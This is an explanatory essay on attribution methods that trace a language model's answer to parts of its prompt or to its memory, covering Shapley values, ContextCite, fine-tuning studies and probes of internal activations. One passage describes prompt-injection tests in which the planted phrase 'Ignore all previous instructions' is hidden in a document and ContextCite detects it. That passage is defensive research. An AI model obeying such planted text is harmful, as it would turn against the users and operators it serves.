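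In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Christoph Molnar argues that older interpretability methods also apply to language models because a language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5). In his example, the prompt is "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and the most likely next token is "No", with a probability of about 36%. A Shapley value for each of the prompt's eight tokens measures how much that token raised or lowered the log-probability of "No". Molnar favors these methods mainly for practical reasons. They need only inputs and outputs, and he thinks research on model internals has so far delivered little to people who use language models.

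His example also illustrates missing background knowledge. The question comes from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, where the reply is "No, this is Patrick", and the exchange became a popular internet joke. The model probably favours "No" because it has learned the scene, but scores for the prompt's tokens can't show this.

To apply the methods to longer texts, researchers must choose which units to score, how to turn an answer into a number, and a limit on the number of model runs. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses all three choices with MExGen, a framework for explaining summaries and answers based on a supplied text.

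MExGen uses a grammar parser to divide the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores large units first, splits only the few with the highest scores, and then scores the smaller pieces. A user can exclude punctuation and standing instructions. Some tasks also need fine units in the answer. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues note in *TokenShapley* that sentence-level methods fall short when a user wants the source of a single name, year or number.

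If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen explains the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the damaged prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_\ell$ is the original answer. If the model returns only text, MExGen uses the similarity between the new answer and the original as the score. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a passage says Beyoncé was born and raised in Houston. Deleting "and raised" changes the answer from "She was born and raised in Houston" to "She was born in Houston", and the similarity score falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Both answers give the same birthplace, so a text-only score partly measures wording.

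In one summarization test, scores from five text-only measures had rank correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with scores from log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities where they are available. Even then, the choice of scale affects how prompt tokens are ranked. Nguyen explained the same output token using its raw score before normalization, its probability and its log-probability, and the resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

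To save model runs, MExGen's version of LIME makes only five or ten damaged copies per unit, whereas ordinary LIME makes thousands regardless of the input's length. It also deletes only a few units at a time to keep the copies close to the original. MExGen's version of SHAP limits deletions to the neighbourhood of the unit it is scoring.

Chat models pose another problem because they usually sample their words from the predicted probabilities, so they may answer the same prompt differently each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows how this affects Shapley values. The calculation uses most partial prompts several times, sometimes as the "before" case and sometimes as the "after" case. These uses cancel when the scores are added up, so the total equals the change in output. If the model gives a new random answer for each use, they no longer cancel and the total can be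 wrong.

The remedy is to store the first answer to each partial prompt and reuse it. For ten features, this also cuts the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers may make the model look less random than it is in use. Another variant needs fewer runs. It slides a window along the prompt, varies only the features inside it and leaves the rest in place. With ten features and a window of three, it needs at most 64 runs if it reuses answers. However, its scores need not add up to the total, and two features with identical roles can get different scores.

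Naudot and colleagues tested these variants on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They gave it a list of a patient's symptoms, asked for the most likely disease and compared each variant's scores with those of the full calculation. The version with stored answers agreed most consistently with the full calculation, the agreement of leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and the sliding window was in between. The full calculation used fresh random answers, so its scores were somewhat noisy.

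### Finding the passage behind an answer

Attribution works better when the answer comes from a document in the prompt. ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, scores each sentence of the document.

1. Make random copies of the document in which each sentence has an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability $p$ of the original response for each copy, and convert it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
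3. Fit a linear model to the results with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as the sentences' scores.

The method converts probabilities to log-odds because a linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability. LASSO suits the problem because only a few sentences usually matter, even in a long document. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

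The effects of words in a short question may not simply add up. In the invented Dallas example, the probability of "Austin" rises from 0.01 to 0.91, an increase of 6.9 in log-odds. The interaction between "Dallas" and "capital" accounts for 4.1 of that increase, and a linear model with one weight per word can't represent this interaction.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests. The first deletes the sentences with the highest scores and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The second, the linear datamodeling score, tests whether the scores predict the effects of other deletions. It takes new random copies $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, where $v_{ji}$ is 1 if copy $j$ keeps sentence $i$ and 0 otherwise, and adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the sentences that remain:

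$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{f(v_j)\bigr\},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_{ji}\bigr\}\Bigr)$$

Here $f(v_j)$ is the actual probability of the original response, and $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A value of 1 would mean that the scores put all the new copies in the right order.

The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, small open models from Meta and Microsoft. They covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries. With 32 damaged copies, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, similarity of meaning, and the model's attention weights (which control how much each token draws on the others). Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

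Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on prompt injection attacks, in which someone plants text such as "Ignore all previous instructions" in a document that a model will read. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time. In another test, they showed Llama only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its earlier answer followed from them. Llama identified its own mistakes substantially better this way than with the whole document.

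MExGen did well in a similar test, which deletes the highest-scoring units until 20% of the tokens are gone and measures the area under the curve of output changes. On questions about Wikipedia passages with Llama-3-8B, its versions of LIME and SHAP scored 56.4 and 57.0, against 38.5 for a standard SHAP tool. Plain leave-one-out scored 54.9, so most of the gain over the SHAP tool didn't require a sophisticated formula. MExGen outperformed the SHAP tool in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset.

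Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked 88 machine-learning practitioners which explanations better accounted for a model's summaries. The practitioners preferred scores from a text-similarity measure to scores from log-probabilities by 57% to 35%, although the log-probability scores had held up best across the automated tests.

In one MExGen example, a news article mentions the M54, and the model's summary refers to a motorway. MExGen gives the phrase containing "M54" a high score, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues take as a sign that the model generalised from the road's name. This interpretation is sensible, but it depends on the background knowledge that the M54 is an English motorway.

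Deletion tests like these can still miss a passage whose contents the model already knows.

### Sensitivity to uninformative words

Changing a prompt can also expose a dependence on text that should make no difference. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) studied models that stand in for consumers in market research. The results here come from a later revision with newer open models. In the main example, Flight A costs 200 dollars and takes five hours, while Flight B costs 350 dollars and takes two. The model has to answer with a single letter.

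Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Meta's Muse Glimmer would choose Flight A from 0.438 to 0.531. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines lowered the probability of that choice from 0.915 to 0.593. Rerunning an identical prompt would not reveal this problem, because the probabilities change only when the text does.

Mohammadi then divided the prompt into 49 pieces and estimated their Shapley values, replacing missing words with underscores. For Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. The "B." at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B." received the largest score. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* reports a related pattern in prompts with worked examples, where the representations of template words and common function words affected performance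 more than those of content words.

Muse Glimmer did take the flights into account, despite the 11.2% figure. Deleting one price or travel time from the full prompt moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, several times that item's Shapley value. When one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models in the study gave it a probability above 0.9. The Shapley values were small because they average over many prompts made up largely of underscores, in which a lone price means little.

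The percentages also depend on how the prompt is divided into units. For another model, Qwen 3.8 27B, the prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit when each word was its own unit. Their share rose to 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped the prompt into ten phrases, and to 64.7% when all the other words formed one unit. The ten-phrase figure includes credit for the words around each price or time.

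In another of Mohammadi's experiments, adding "only" before the lower price made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in the original question. But across 1,024 slightly different wordings, adding "only" raised the probability of that choice in 347, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. Evidence that a model uses a fact such as (Dallas, located in, Texas) should therefore come from many phrasings of the question.

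### When the model's own words receive credit

Longer answers complicate attribution because it is split between the prompt and the model's own words. In Nguyen's experiment with 120 questions, formatting markers received 36% of the attribution, the model's own words 29%, the question 25%, and standing instructions 10%. Much of the formatting markers' share went to the marker at the start of the text, which tends to attract attribution even though it carries no content.

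Such scores only show which of all the available words, including the model's own, helped to predict the next one. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading them as an account of how the prompt influenced the answer. For example, if a model's summary of a report contains a false claim, and most of the credit for the claim goes to the words just before it in the summary, a developer would commit this fallacy by concluding that the report played no part.

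Nguyen proposes a five-part specification for every attribution to prevent this mistake. To find what in the report led to the false claim, the developer would specify the claim as the output, hold the earlier words of the summary fixed and make only the report eligible for credit. When Nguyen made the equivalent change for the 120 questions, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed. All these results come from integrated gradients on answers of at most 16 tokens, so the percentages may differ for long reasoning.

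Holding the model's own words fixed has a drawback too, because it leaves out indirect influence. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin", then "Dallas" influences "Austin" partly by leading the model to write "Texas". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) includes this indirect influence. Despite the title, its graph links the words of the prompt and the answer, not features inside the model.

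Their method, CAGE, first scales the credit for each generated word so that it adds up to 1. It then passes the credit that went to generated words back to the prompt. Suppose "Austin" gets 0.5 of its credit from "Texas", 0.4 from "capital" and 0.1 directly from "Dallas", while "Texas" gets 0.9 from "Dallas" and 0.1 from "state". The total for "Dallas" is

$$0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$$

"Capital" keeps 0.4, and "state" receives the other 0.05. Walker and Ewetz tested the method on multi-step tasks with four small open models and found average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. The method discards negative influences. Walker and Ewetz present it as a simplified way to trace influence rather than a description of the model's internal computation.

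The trade-off for unstated relations is that the graph includes "Texas" because the model wrote it down, but the final scores for the prompt leave it out. If the model answers "Austin" straight away, neither the graph nor the scores can include "Texas".

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Deleting "Dallas" from the running example leaves "The capital of the state containing is", so the broken grammar may account for some of the fall in the probability of "Austin". Replacing the word with an underscore has a similar problem. Mohammadi notes that a model can respond strongly to a row of underscores, or fill in the missing information from the remaining words.

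Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap by averaging over everything that could fill it. Their score for the word at position $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_w P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ at } i)\;P(w \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

where $w$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. Unlikely replacements count for little. The weight $P(w \mid \text{rest of the prompt})$ has to take account of the words on both sides, whereas a language model predicts only forwards. Shilpika and colleagues therefore use Bayes' rule: they multiply the probability of $w$ after the preceding words by the probability of the following words given $w$, and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

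Suppose, with invented numbers, that only four cities could plausibly fill the position of "Dallas":

| City | Weight | Probability of "Austin" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.182 |
| Houston | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |
| Atlanta | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Chicago | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The products add up to 0.368, so the score for "Dallas" is $\log(0.91/0.368)$, or about 0.9. If only Dallas and Houston were plausible, with equal weight, the score would be about 0.006, and "Dallas" would seem unimportant because Houston leads to the same answer. A negative score means replacements tend to make the answer more likely than the original word does.

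Shilpika and colleagues tested eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters on seven prompts. One prompt labelled a text about the Cassini space probe "Passage" and asked when the launch took place. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer, and part of the word "Passage" had a negative score. The answer was clearer when the label was "Sentence". On standard tests across six of the models, the method usually outperformed or came close to LIME and four other methods. It requires a lot of computation because each position in the prompt needs a calculation for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues say that their method concerns the distribution of text and does not try to describe how a model represents knowledge.

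For an unstated relation, the individual replacements are more informative than the average. If the most likely answer is "Austin" for Dallas and Houston but "Springfield" for Chicago, the model's answers follow state borders. This would be better evidence of geographical knowledge than a high score for "Dallas". It wouldn't show how the model gets its answers, since it could have memorised a capital for each city. Molnar makes the more general point that swapping place names keeps the sentence plausible but changes the meaning of the score.

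### Adding a premise

Deletion and replacement both act on words already in the prompt. An investigator can instead add an altered version of the missing relation, for example by putting "Suppose Dallas were in Kansas" before the question. Kansas, whose capital is Topeka, is a better choice than Oklahoma, because a model could produce half of "Oklahoma City" by copying the state's name.

The table shows the results this test would ideally give for the two imaginary models from the theory. The two-step model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, while the direct model has a single stored link from Dallas to Austin.

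| Change to the prompt | Two-step model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Dallas" | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Replace "Dallas" with "Houston" | Austin | Austin, if it has stored a link for Houston |
| Add "Suppose Dallas were in Kansas" | Topeka | Austin |
| Add "Suppose Denver were in Kansas" | Austin | Austin |

Only the premise about Dallas distinguishes between the models. The premise about Denver is a control. If it also produces "Topeka", the model is probably reacting to the word "Kansas" and not to the claim about where Dallas is. A second control would add the true statement that Dallas is in Texas, which should not change the answer.

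A real model may be able to use both methods. An answer of "Topeka" would show that the model can work from a city's state to the capital when the prompt names the state, but the model might still have used a stored link to answer the original question. The premise itself could cause the model to switch methods.

The answer "Austin" would also be ambiguous. The model might have a direct link, or it might normally use the location of Dallas but reject a premise it has learned is false. A model can miss a changed premise even when the prompt states it plainly, as GPT-4o mini did on the altered trolley problem.

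Even so, changing where the prompt says Dallas is can show whether the answer responds to the city's location, whereas deleting "Dallas" shows only that the answer depends on the name. For an everyday rule such as "heat melts ice", the same test might begin with "Suppose ice turned to sand when heated". The investigator has to think of the relation first, so the method can test a guess about background knowledge but can't find a relation that nobody suspected.

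In a related experiment, Mohammadi added a description of the customer before the flight question. The sentence "You are a consumer" lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562 but received only about 1% of the credit. The share of the question's credit that went to the prices and travel times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. The sentence seems to have acted mainly by changing how the model responded to the rest of the prompt.

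A premise about Dallas could work the same way, changing the effect of "Dallas" and "capital" while having a low attribution score itself. The score would then be a poor measure of the premise's importance. A better measure is how much the premise raises the log-odds of "Topeka" against "Austin". Mohammadi's experiment did not alter a fact that links the question to its answer, and neither flight was the correct choice. With the Dallas premise, the investigator can write down the expected answer before running the model.

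## Experiments that control what the model already knows

As in the pandas example, a passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model had already learned its contents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this among the limitations of ContextCite. They describe it as unintuitive rather than an error, because the method provides contributive attribution, which identifies the passages that caused the response, and this passage didn't cause it.

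Suppose a passage raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.90. Leave-one-out, measured in log-probability, gives the passage a score of $\log(0.90/0.30)$, or 1.10. If the model had already learned the fact, the probability might be 0.93 without the passage and 0.95 with it. The score would then be only $\log(0.95/0.93)$, or 0.02, although the passage supports the answer equally well in both cases.

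Duplicate sentences cause the same problem, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that ContextCite's linear model may become inaccurate when a document has many of them. Background knowledge acts like a duplicate sentence, except that deleting text from the prompt can't remove it.

To measure the problem, researchers have to know what a model learned in training. Developers of most models don't publish their training data, so researchers either train a model on new material themselves or test what it can already recall.

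### Teaching a model some of the passages

Trinh and colleagues took the teaching approach. They compared each of three open models (Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) with a copy they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

They then built a dataset called WMDP-Cyber++ from 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They chose six passages for each question in four steps.

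1. They split the fine-tuning documents into chunks of 500 tokens and searched for the ten chunks closest to the question and its correct answer.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the relevance of each chunk from 0 to 10, and the best three became the "known" passages.
3. They repeated the search in a second collection that the fine-tuning had left out, which gave three "new" passages.
4. They shuffled the six passages, and GPT-4o joined them into one readable document without adding or dropping facts. Markers kept track of where each passage began.

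The models learned from fine-tuning. Without any passages, Llama's accuracy on the questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite and three other attribution methods. AttriBoT is a fast approximation of leave-one-out. TracLLM repeatedly splits a long text in half and follows the parts with the highest scores. TokenShapley, by Xiao and colleagues, compares the model's internal representations of the answer with those of the passages.

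**Consistency** is the agreement between a method's ranking of the passages for the original model and its ranking for the fine-tuned copy. Trinh and colleagues measured it with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1}\rho^{\,d-1}A_d$$

Here $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. The main results use $\rho = 0.5$, which gives agreement on the top passage half of the weight, agreement on the top two a quarter, and so on.

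The four methods scored between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so the lowest scores are barely better than chance. The highest could come from fairly small changes at the top of the list, because two rankings that differ only in the order of the first two passages score only about 0.5.

After fine-tuning, scores also tended to be lower for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all work from the probability of the response. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. The drop in the other three methods' scores is expected from Cohen-Wang and colleagues' caveat and is probably the study's most direct evidence for it.

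**Source separation** is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as known or new. Trinh and colleagues measured it only on questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages but the original model got wrong. Half of the passages were known, so guessing would score 0.50. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama.

None of the four methods was designed to produce such labels, so Trinh and colleagues wrote rules to convert scores into labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as new if it gets at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one sixth when there are six passages. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they divide each positive score by the highest one to get a number $s$ between 0 and 1. They also measure how well the model can produce its response without any passages, and call this $p$. A passage with a positive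 score counts as new if

$$s \ge p(1-s), \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s \ge \frac{p}{1+p}$$

If the model can reproduce its response perfectly from memory, $p$ is 1 and a passage needs at least half the top score to count as new. All these rules assume that if deleting a relevant passage barely affects the response, the model already knew what was in it.

The same methods mostly look much better on tests that delete text. The table shows each method's consistency alongside its linear datamodeling score, which measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of new deletions. The ranges cover all three models, and those in the second column also cover three standard datasets of questions and news summaries.

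| Method | Consistency after fine-tuning | Prediction of new deletions |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.39–0.56 | 0.77–0.97 |
| AttriBoT | 0.34–0.47 | 0.75–0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.34–0.37 | 0.64–0.82 |
| TokenShapley | 0.42–0.46 | 0.11–0.56 |

ContextCite can thus predict the effect of deleting a sentence very well, yet rank the same passages quite differently once the model has learned more. TokenShapley predicted the effects of deletions poorly but was about as consistent as the other methods. However, the two columns come from different data. The consistency figures are for the cybersecurity questions, and a stricter comparison would measure deletion predictions on those questions too.

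### What the near-chance results show

Whether the low scores are mistakes depends on what "contribution" means. If it means the effect of removing a passage, a low score is correct for a passage the model already knows. Rankings should also change after fine-tuning, because removing the same passage can affect the fine-tuned model differently. On this definition, low consistency reflects differences between the models, not a fault in the methods.

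Trinh and colleagues argue instead that a passage that supports a correct answer should score highly whether or not the model already knew its contents. They warn that a system could discard a passage with a low score even though a reader needs it to check the answer, and they criticise SelfCite, a 2025 method that rewards models for citations based on such scores. Their requirement is reasonable for citations, but a score that stays high for a passage with no effect on the answer is no longer a causal explanation of that answer and is closer to corroborative attribution.

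The source-separation result is also hard to interpret because Trinh and colleagues measured it on questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any passages. Removing any single passage from these prompts may therefore change very little, whether the passage is known or new. An irrelevant passage would also get a low score, and the rules would label it as known. A result near 0.50 is roughly what to expect from deletion-based methods on these questions.

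Trinh and colleagues partly tested whether better rules would have helped by varying the cut-off between "known" and "new" across its whole range. On the two smaller models, no cut-off did noticeably better than chance. Combining the scores with other information might still work, but the scores alone seem to contain almost no information about whether a passage was in the fine-tuning documents.

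The labels record only whether the model saw a passage in training. A model may have seen a passage and still read the answer from the prompt, or it may ignore a new passage and answer from memory. A detector that perfectly identified which source the model used could therefore do badly on this test.

Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text. The models were fine-tuned on a narrow set of documents three times, whereas a common fact appears in many places and wordings in pretraining data. Fine-tuning can also change how a model processes prompts in general. Testing a copy fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much the rankings change for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity knowledge. The original models may also have learned some of the contents of the "new" passages before fine-tuning. Trinh and colleagues chose fine-tuning because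 it let them control what the models learned, and they suggest repeating the test with other settings.

The paper is also ambiguous about its training data. It mostly describes the data as a collection of documents, but under its definition of source separation, the questions and correct answers come from the training data too. If the models trained on the questions, they could have memorised the answers instead of learning them from the "known" passages. The rise to 96.8% makes this worth checking.

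The study's accuracy ratios deserve some caution too. One ratio measures whether the $k$ highest-scoring passages are enough to answer the questions, and the other measures whether they are necessary:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top only}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}} \qquad \text{Removal impact} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}$$

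"Acc" is the original model's accuracy when given all six passages, none, only the top passages, or all but the top passages. Qwen3 32B got the full benefit of the document, a utility of 1.00, from TracLLM's top three passages alone. Leaving them out removed only 0.44 of that benefit, so the other three passages evidently contained much of the same information.

Both ratios divide by the gain in accuracy from reading the whole document. For Llama, all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, after rounding. This would happen if the document gave Llama a net gain of only eight correct answers, in which case a single question would move a ratio by 0.125, enough to change the order of the methods. It would also happen if the accuracies had been rounded to whole percentage points and the gain was eight points, or about 160 of the 1,987 questions. The consistency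 and source-separation results aren't affected because they don't use these ratios.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied knowledge that models acquired in pretraining. They tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on Wikipedia passages. Half the passages were from before March 2017, which the models had presumably seen, and half were from after February 2018, which the researchers treated as unseen. They ran each model with and without each passage and measured how the model's internal activations changed.

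A simple classifier could use these changes to tell seen passages from unseen ones. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random seen passage above a random unseen one, was between 0.71 and 0.95. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to a passage's text scored only 0.55 to 0.60. A model therefore contains information about earlier exposure even when its outputs show little of it.

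But old and recent articles may differ in ways other than whether the model saw them. Yu and colleagues checked that differences in topic didn't explain the result, though the classifier failed on another benchmark, MIMIR. They also say that their method doesn't establish which source a given answer used. A model that has seen a passage can answer from memory but doesn't necessarily do so.

### Forcing a model to use memory or text

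An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by leaving the model only one source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* with AttriWiki, a dataset they built from 20,000 Wikipedia pages.

They selected up to three names of people, places or other entities from each page and asked the model about each name in three ways, without showing it the page. They counted a name as known if the model produced it at least once. They then wrote two kinds of prompt.

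- For a known name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it.
- For an unknown name, they left it in the passage and removed a different name, so the model had to read it.

Each prompt ended with a short cue that described the entity and left its name to be filled in. The procedure produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The labels rest on the assumption that a model failing all three tests doesn't know the name, which will sometimes be wrong.

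Brink and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to tell recalled answers from read ones. Their main probe blends the activations $h_\ell$ from all the layers of the network and applies a linear formula:

$$\bar h = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot \bar h + b)$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the model recalled the answer, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training determines $w$, $b$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, which add up to 1.

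The measure of success was macro-F1, which gives the two kinds of answer equal weight, even if one is more common. The main probe reached 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 when it read the last token of the name. The best result overall, 0.96, came from a small neural network on Mistral.

The wording of the prompts could explain part of this success. Classifiers with access to the passages but not the model reached 0.65 to 0.67. Prompts for known names contained more general vocabulary, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while prompts for unknown names had more words like "towns". The probes clearly use more than these clues, but 0.65 is a better baseline for them than 0.50.

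The probes also worked on questions from other datasets. SQuAD supplies a paragraph containing the answer to each question, and Brink and colleagues removed the questions the model could answer without it. Accuracy on the rest was at least 92%. On WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs, it was at least 95%. But every SQuAD answer was labeled "read" and every WebQuestions answer "recalled", so a probe that only detected whether the prompt contained a paragraph would get nearly all of them right.

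Brink and colleagues tested this possibility by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers as recalled. They then made the task harder by using unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the correct answer. On Llama, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and the small neural network's fell to 54%, close to chance. The neural network apparently relied heavily on whether the answer was visible in the prompt. But some of the linear probe's apparent errors may have been correct labels, because the model could have copied the answer from the paragraph.

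When the model knew the answer and the paragraph also contained it, the probe labelled 87.1% of the answers as read from the paragraph. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually use the text when either source would do. The result shows that the probe isn't simply detecting whether the model knows a fact. But nobody knows the true source of these answers, so the labels can't be checked. A probe trained only on cases with a single source might label an answer as read whenever a relevant paragraph contains it, even if the model recalled it from memory.

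The figures from AttriWiki and WMDP-Cyber++ look as if they belong on one scale, with 0.96 far ahead of 0.52. They answer different questions.

| | WMDP-Cyber++ | AttriWiki |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | Each of six passages | The model's answer |
| What the label records | Whether the passage was in the fine-tuning documents | Whether the model had to recall the answer or read it |
| Sources available to the model | Memory and passages together | Only one |
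| Evidence for the label | Attribution scores and a fixed rule | Internal activations and thousands of labelled examples |
| Measure | Share of correct labels | Macro-F1 |
| Reference level | 0.50 | 0.65–0.67 from the text alone |

AttriWiki deliberately leaves out cases where the model could draw on either its memory or the text, which are the cases WMDP-Cyber++ was designed to study. A fair comparison would apply the probes to the fine-tuned models and use the same labels for both. It would also need an independent way to establish which source the model used, which neither dataset provides when memory and text agree.

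Brink and colleagues still found a practical use for the labels. Errors were up to 70% more common when a question needed background knowledge but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant paragraph, and about 30% more common when a question needed the paragraph but the model seemed to rely on memory. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

### Components that serve memory or context

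A probe shows that information about the source is present in a model, but not which parts of the model retrieve the answer. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts among the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads.

Kahardipraja and colleagues tested a model with passages that contradict what it has memorized. In one example, the passage falsely states that the boxer Mike Tyson worked as a firefighter, and the question asks for his occupation. An answer of "firefighter" must come from the passage, and "boxer" from memory. They passed the answer's score back through the network to find how much each attention head contributed. They then compared answers taken from false passages with correct answers given without a passage, and picked the 100 heads whose contributions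 most favored the text and the 100 whose contributions most favored memory.

Switching off 20 of the relevant heads lowered Llama's performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and on whether the prompt included a passage. Switching off randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The heads' roles overlap, though. Disabling the context heads also hurt answers to questions without a passage, probably because some of these heads help process the question.

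In another experiment, Kahardipraja and colleagues copied the output of memory heads from a prompt about one person into a question about someone else. The answer contained the first person's details, such as a birthplace or occupation, in 35% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 7% to 13% for random heads. The memory heads therefore carry information about particular facts, not just a signal that the model is using its memory.

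They also trained a probe on the heads that copy text from the passage. It distinguished answers taken from the text from recalled ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 on the three models tested. The heads' attention also located the source of the copied token at least 84% of the time. But they trained the probe on false passages, where the text and the model's memory give different answers. It might be detecting the conflict, or how the model resolved it, and could be less accurate when the text and memory agree. The study also leaves out the other main components of a transformer, the feed-forward layers, which other research has linked to stored facts.

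*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) also found that models use different pathways to answer from memory and from a passage, and identified a few attention heads that point to the source text. The claim that these pathways are partly separate seems fairly well supported, at least for short factual answers from small models.

A probe trained on one kind of conflict between the prompt and the model's knowledge can do poorly on another kind. Brink and colleagues compared their probe with an earlier one that Tighidet and colleagues had trained on conflicts, using prompts that contain a false statement contradicting what the model knows. The Brink probe was trained without any conflicts but did better on all three models, with a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 against 0.64 to 0.76.

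*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 factual questions and found that how often a model follows a false passage also depends heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed a false statement 99.1% of the time when it appeared just before the question, but 85.1% of the time when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Instructions had a larger effect. Across five models, telling the model to use its own knowledge cut the rate from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%. A conflict test measures whether a model follows the passage or its own knowledge under particular conditions, so its results may be of little use for understanding prompts where the two agree.

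In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied agreement between a document and a model's own knowledge. They gave four models a document that either stated a fact, such as the capital of France, or was about something unrelated, such as snow on the hills, and then asked for the fact. The model answered "Paris" in both cases. When asked where the answer came from, it named the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

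Afendulev and colleagues then copied the model's stored activations for the question and answer from one run into the other. The document and all the words stayed the same, but in every eligible case on all four models, the model now named the source from the run that had supplied the activations. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the source it named.

The experiment shows that answering a question leaves a trace related to the source and that this trace affects what the model later reports. Afendulev and colleagues couldn't determine whether the trace records that the document contained the answer or that the model used it. The same doubt applies to the 87.1% result from AttriWiki. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) adds that even if editing a representation changes which source a model follows, the unedited model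 may not use that representation to choose.

### From the source to the relation

Even if all these difficulties were solved and a detector could always tell whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt, it would return "memory" for the Dallas prompt, which comes with no document. That would be correct for the two-step model, the direct model, and a model that had wrongly learned that Dallas is in Georgia and answered "Atlanta".

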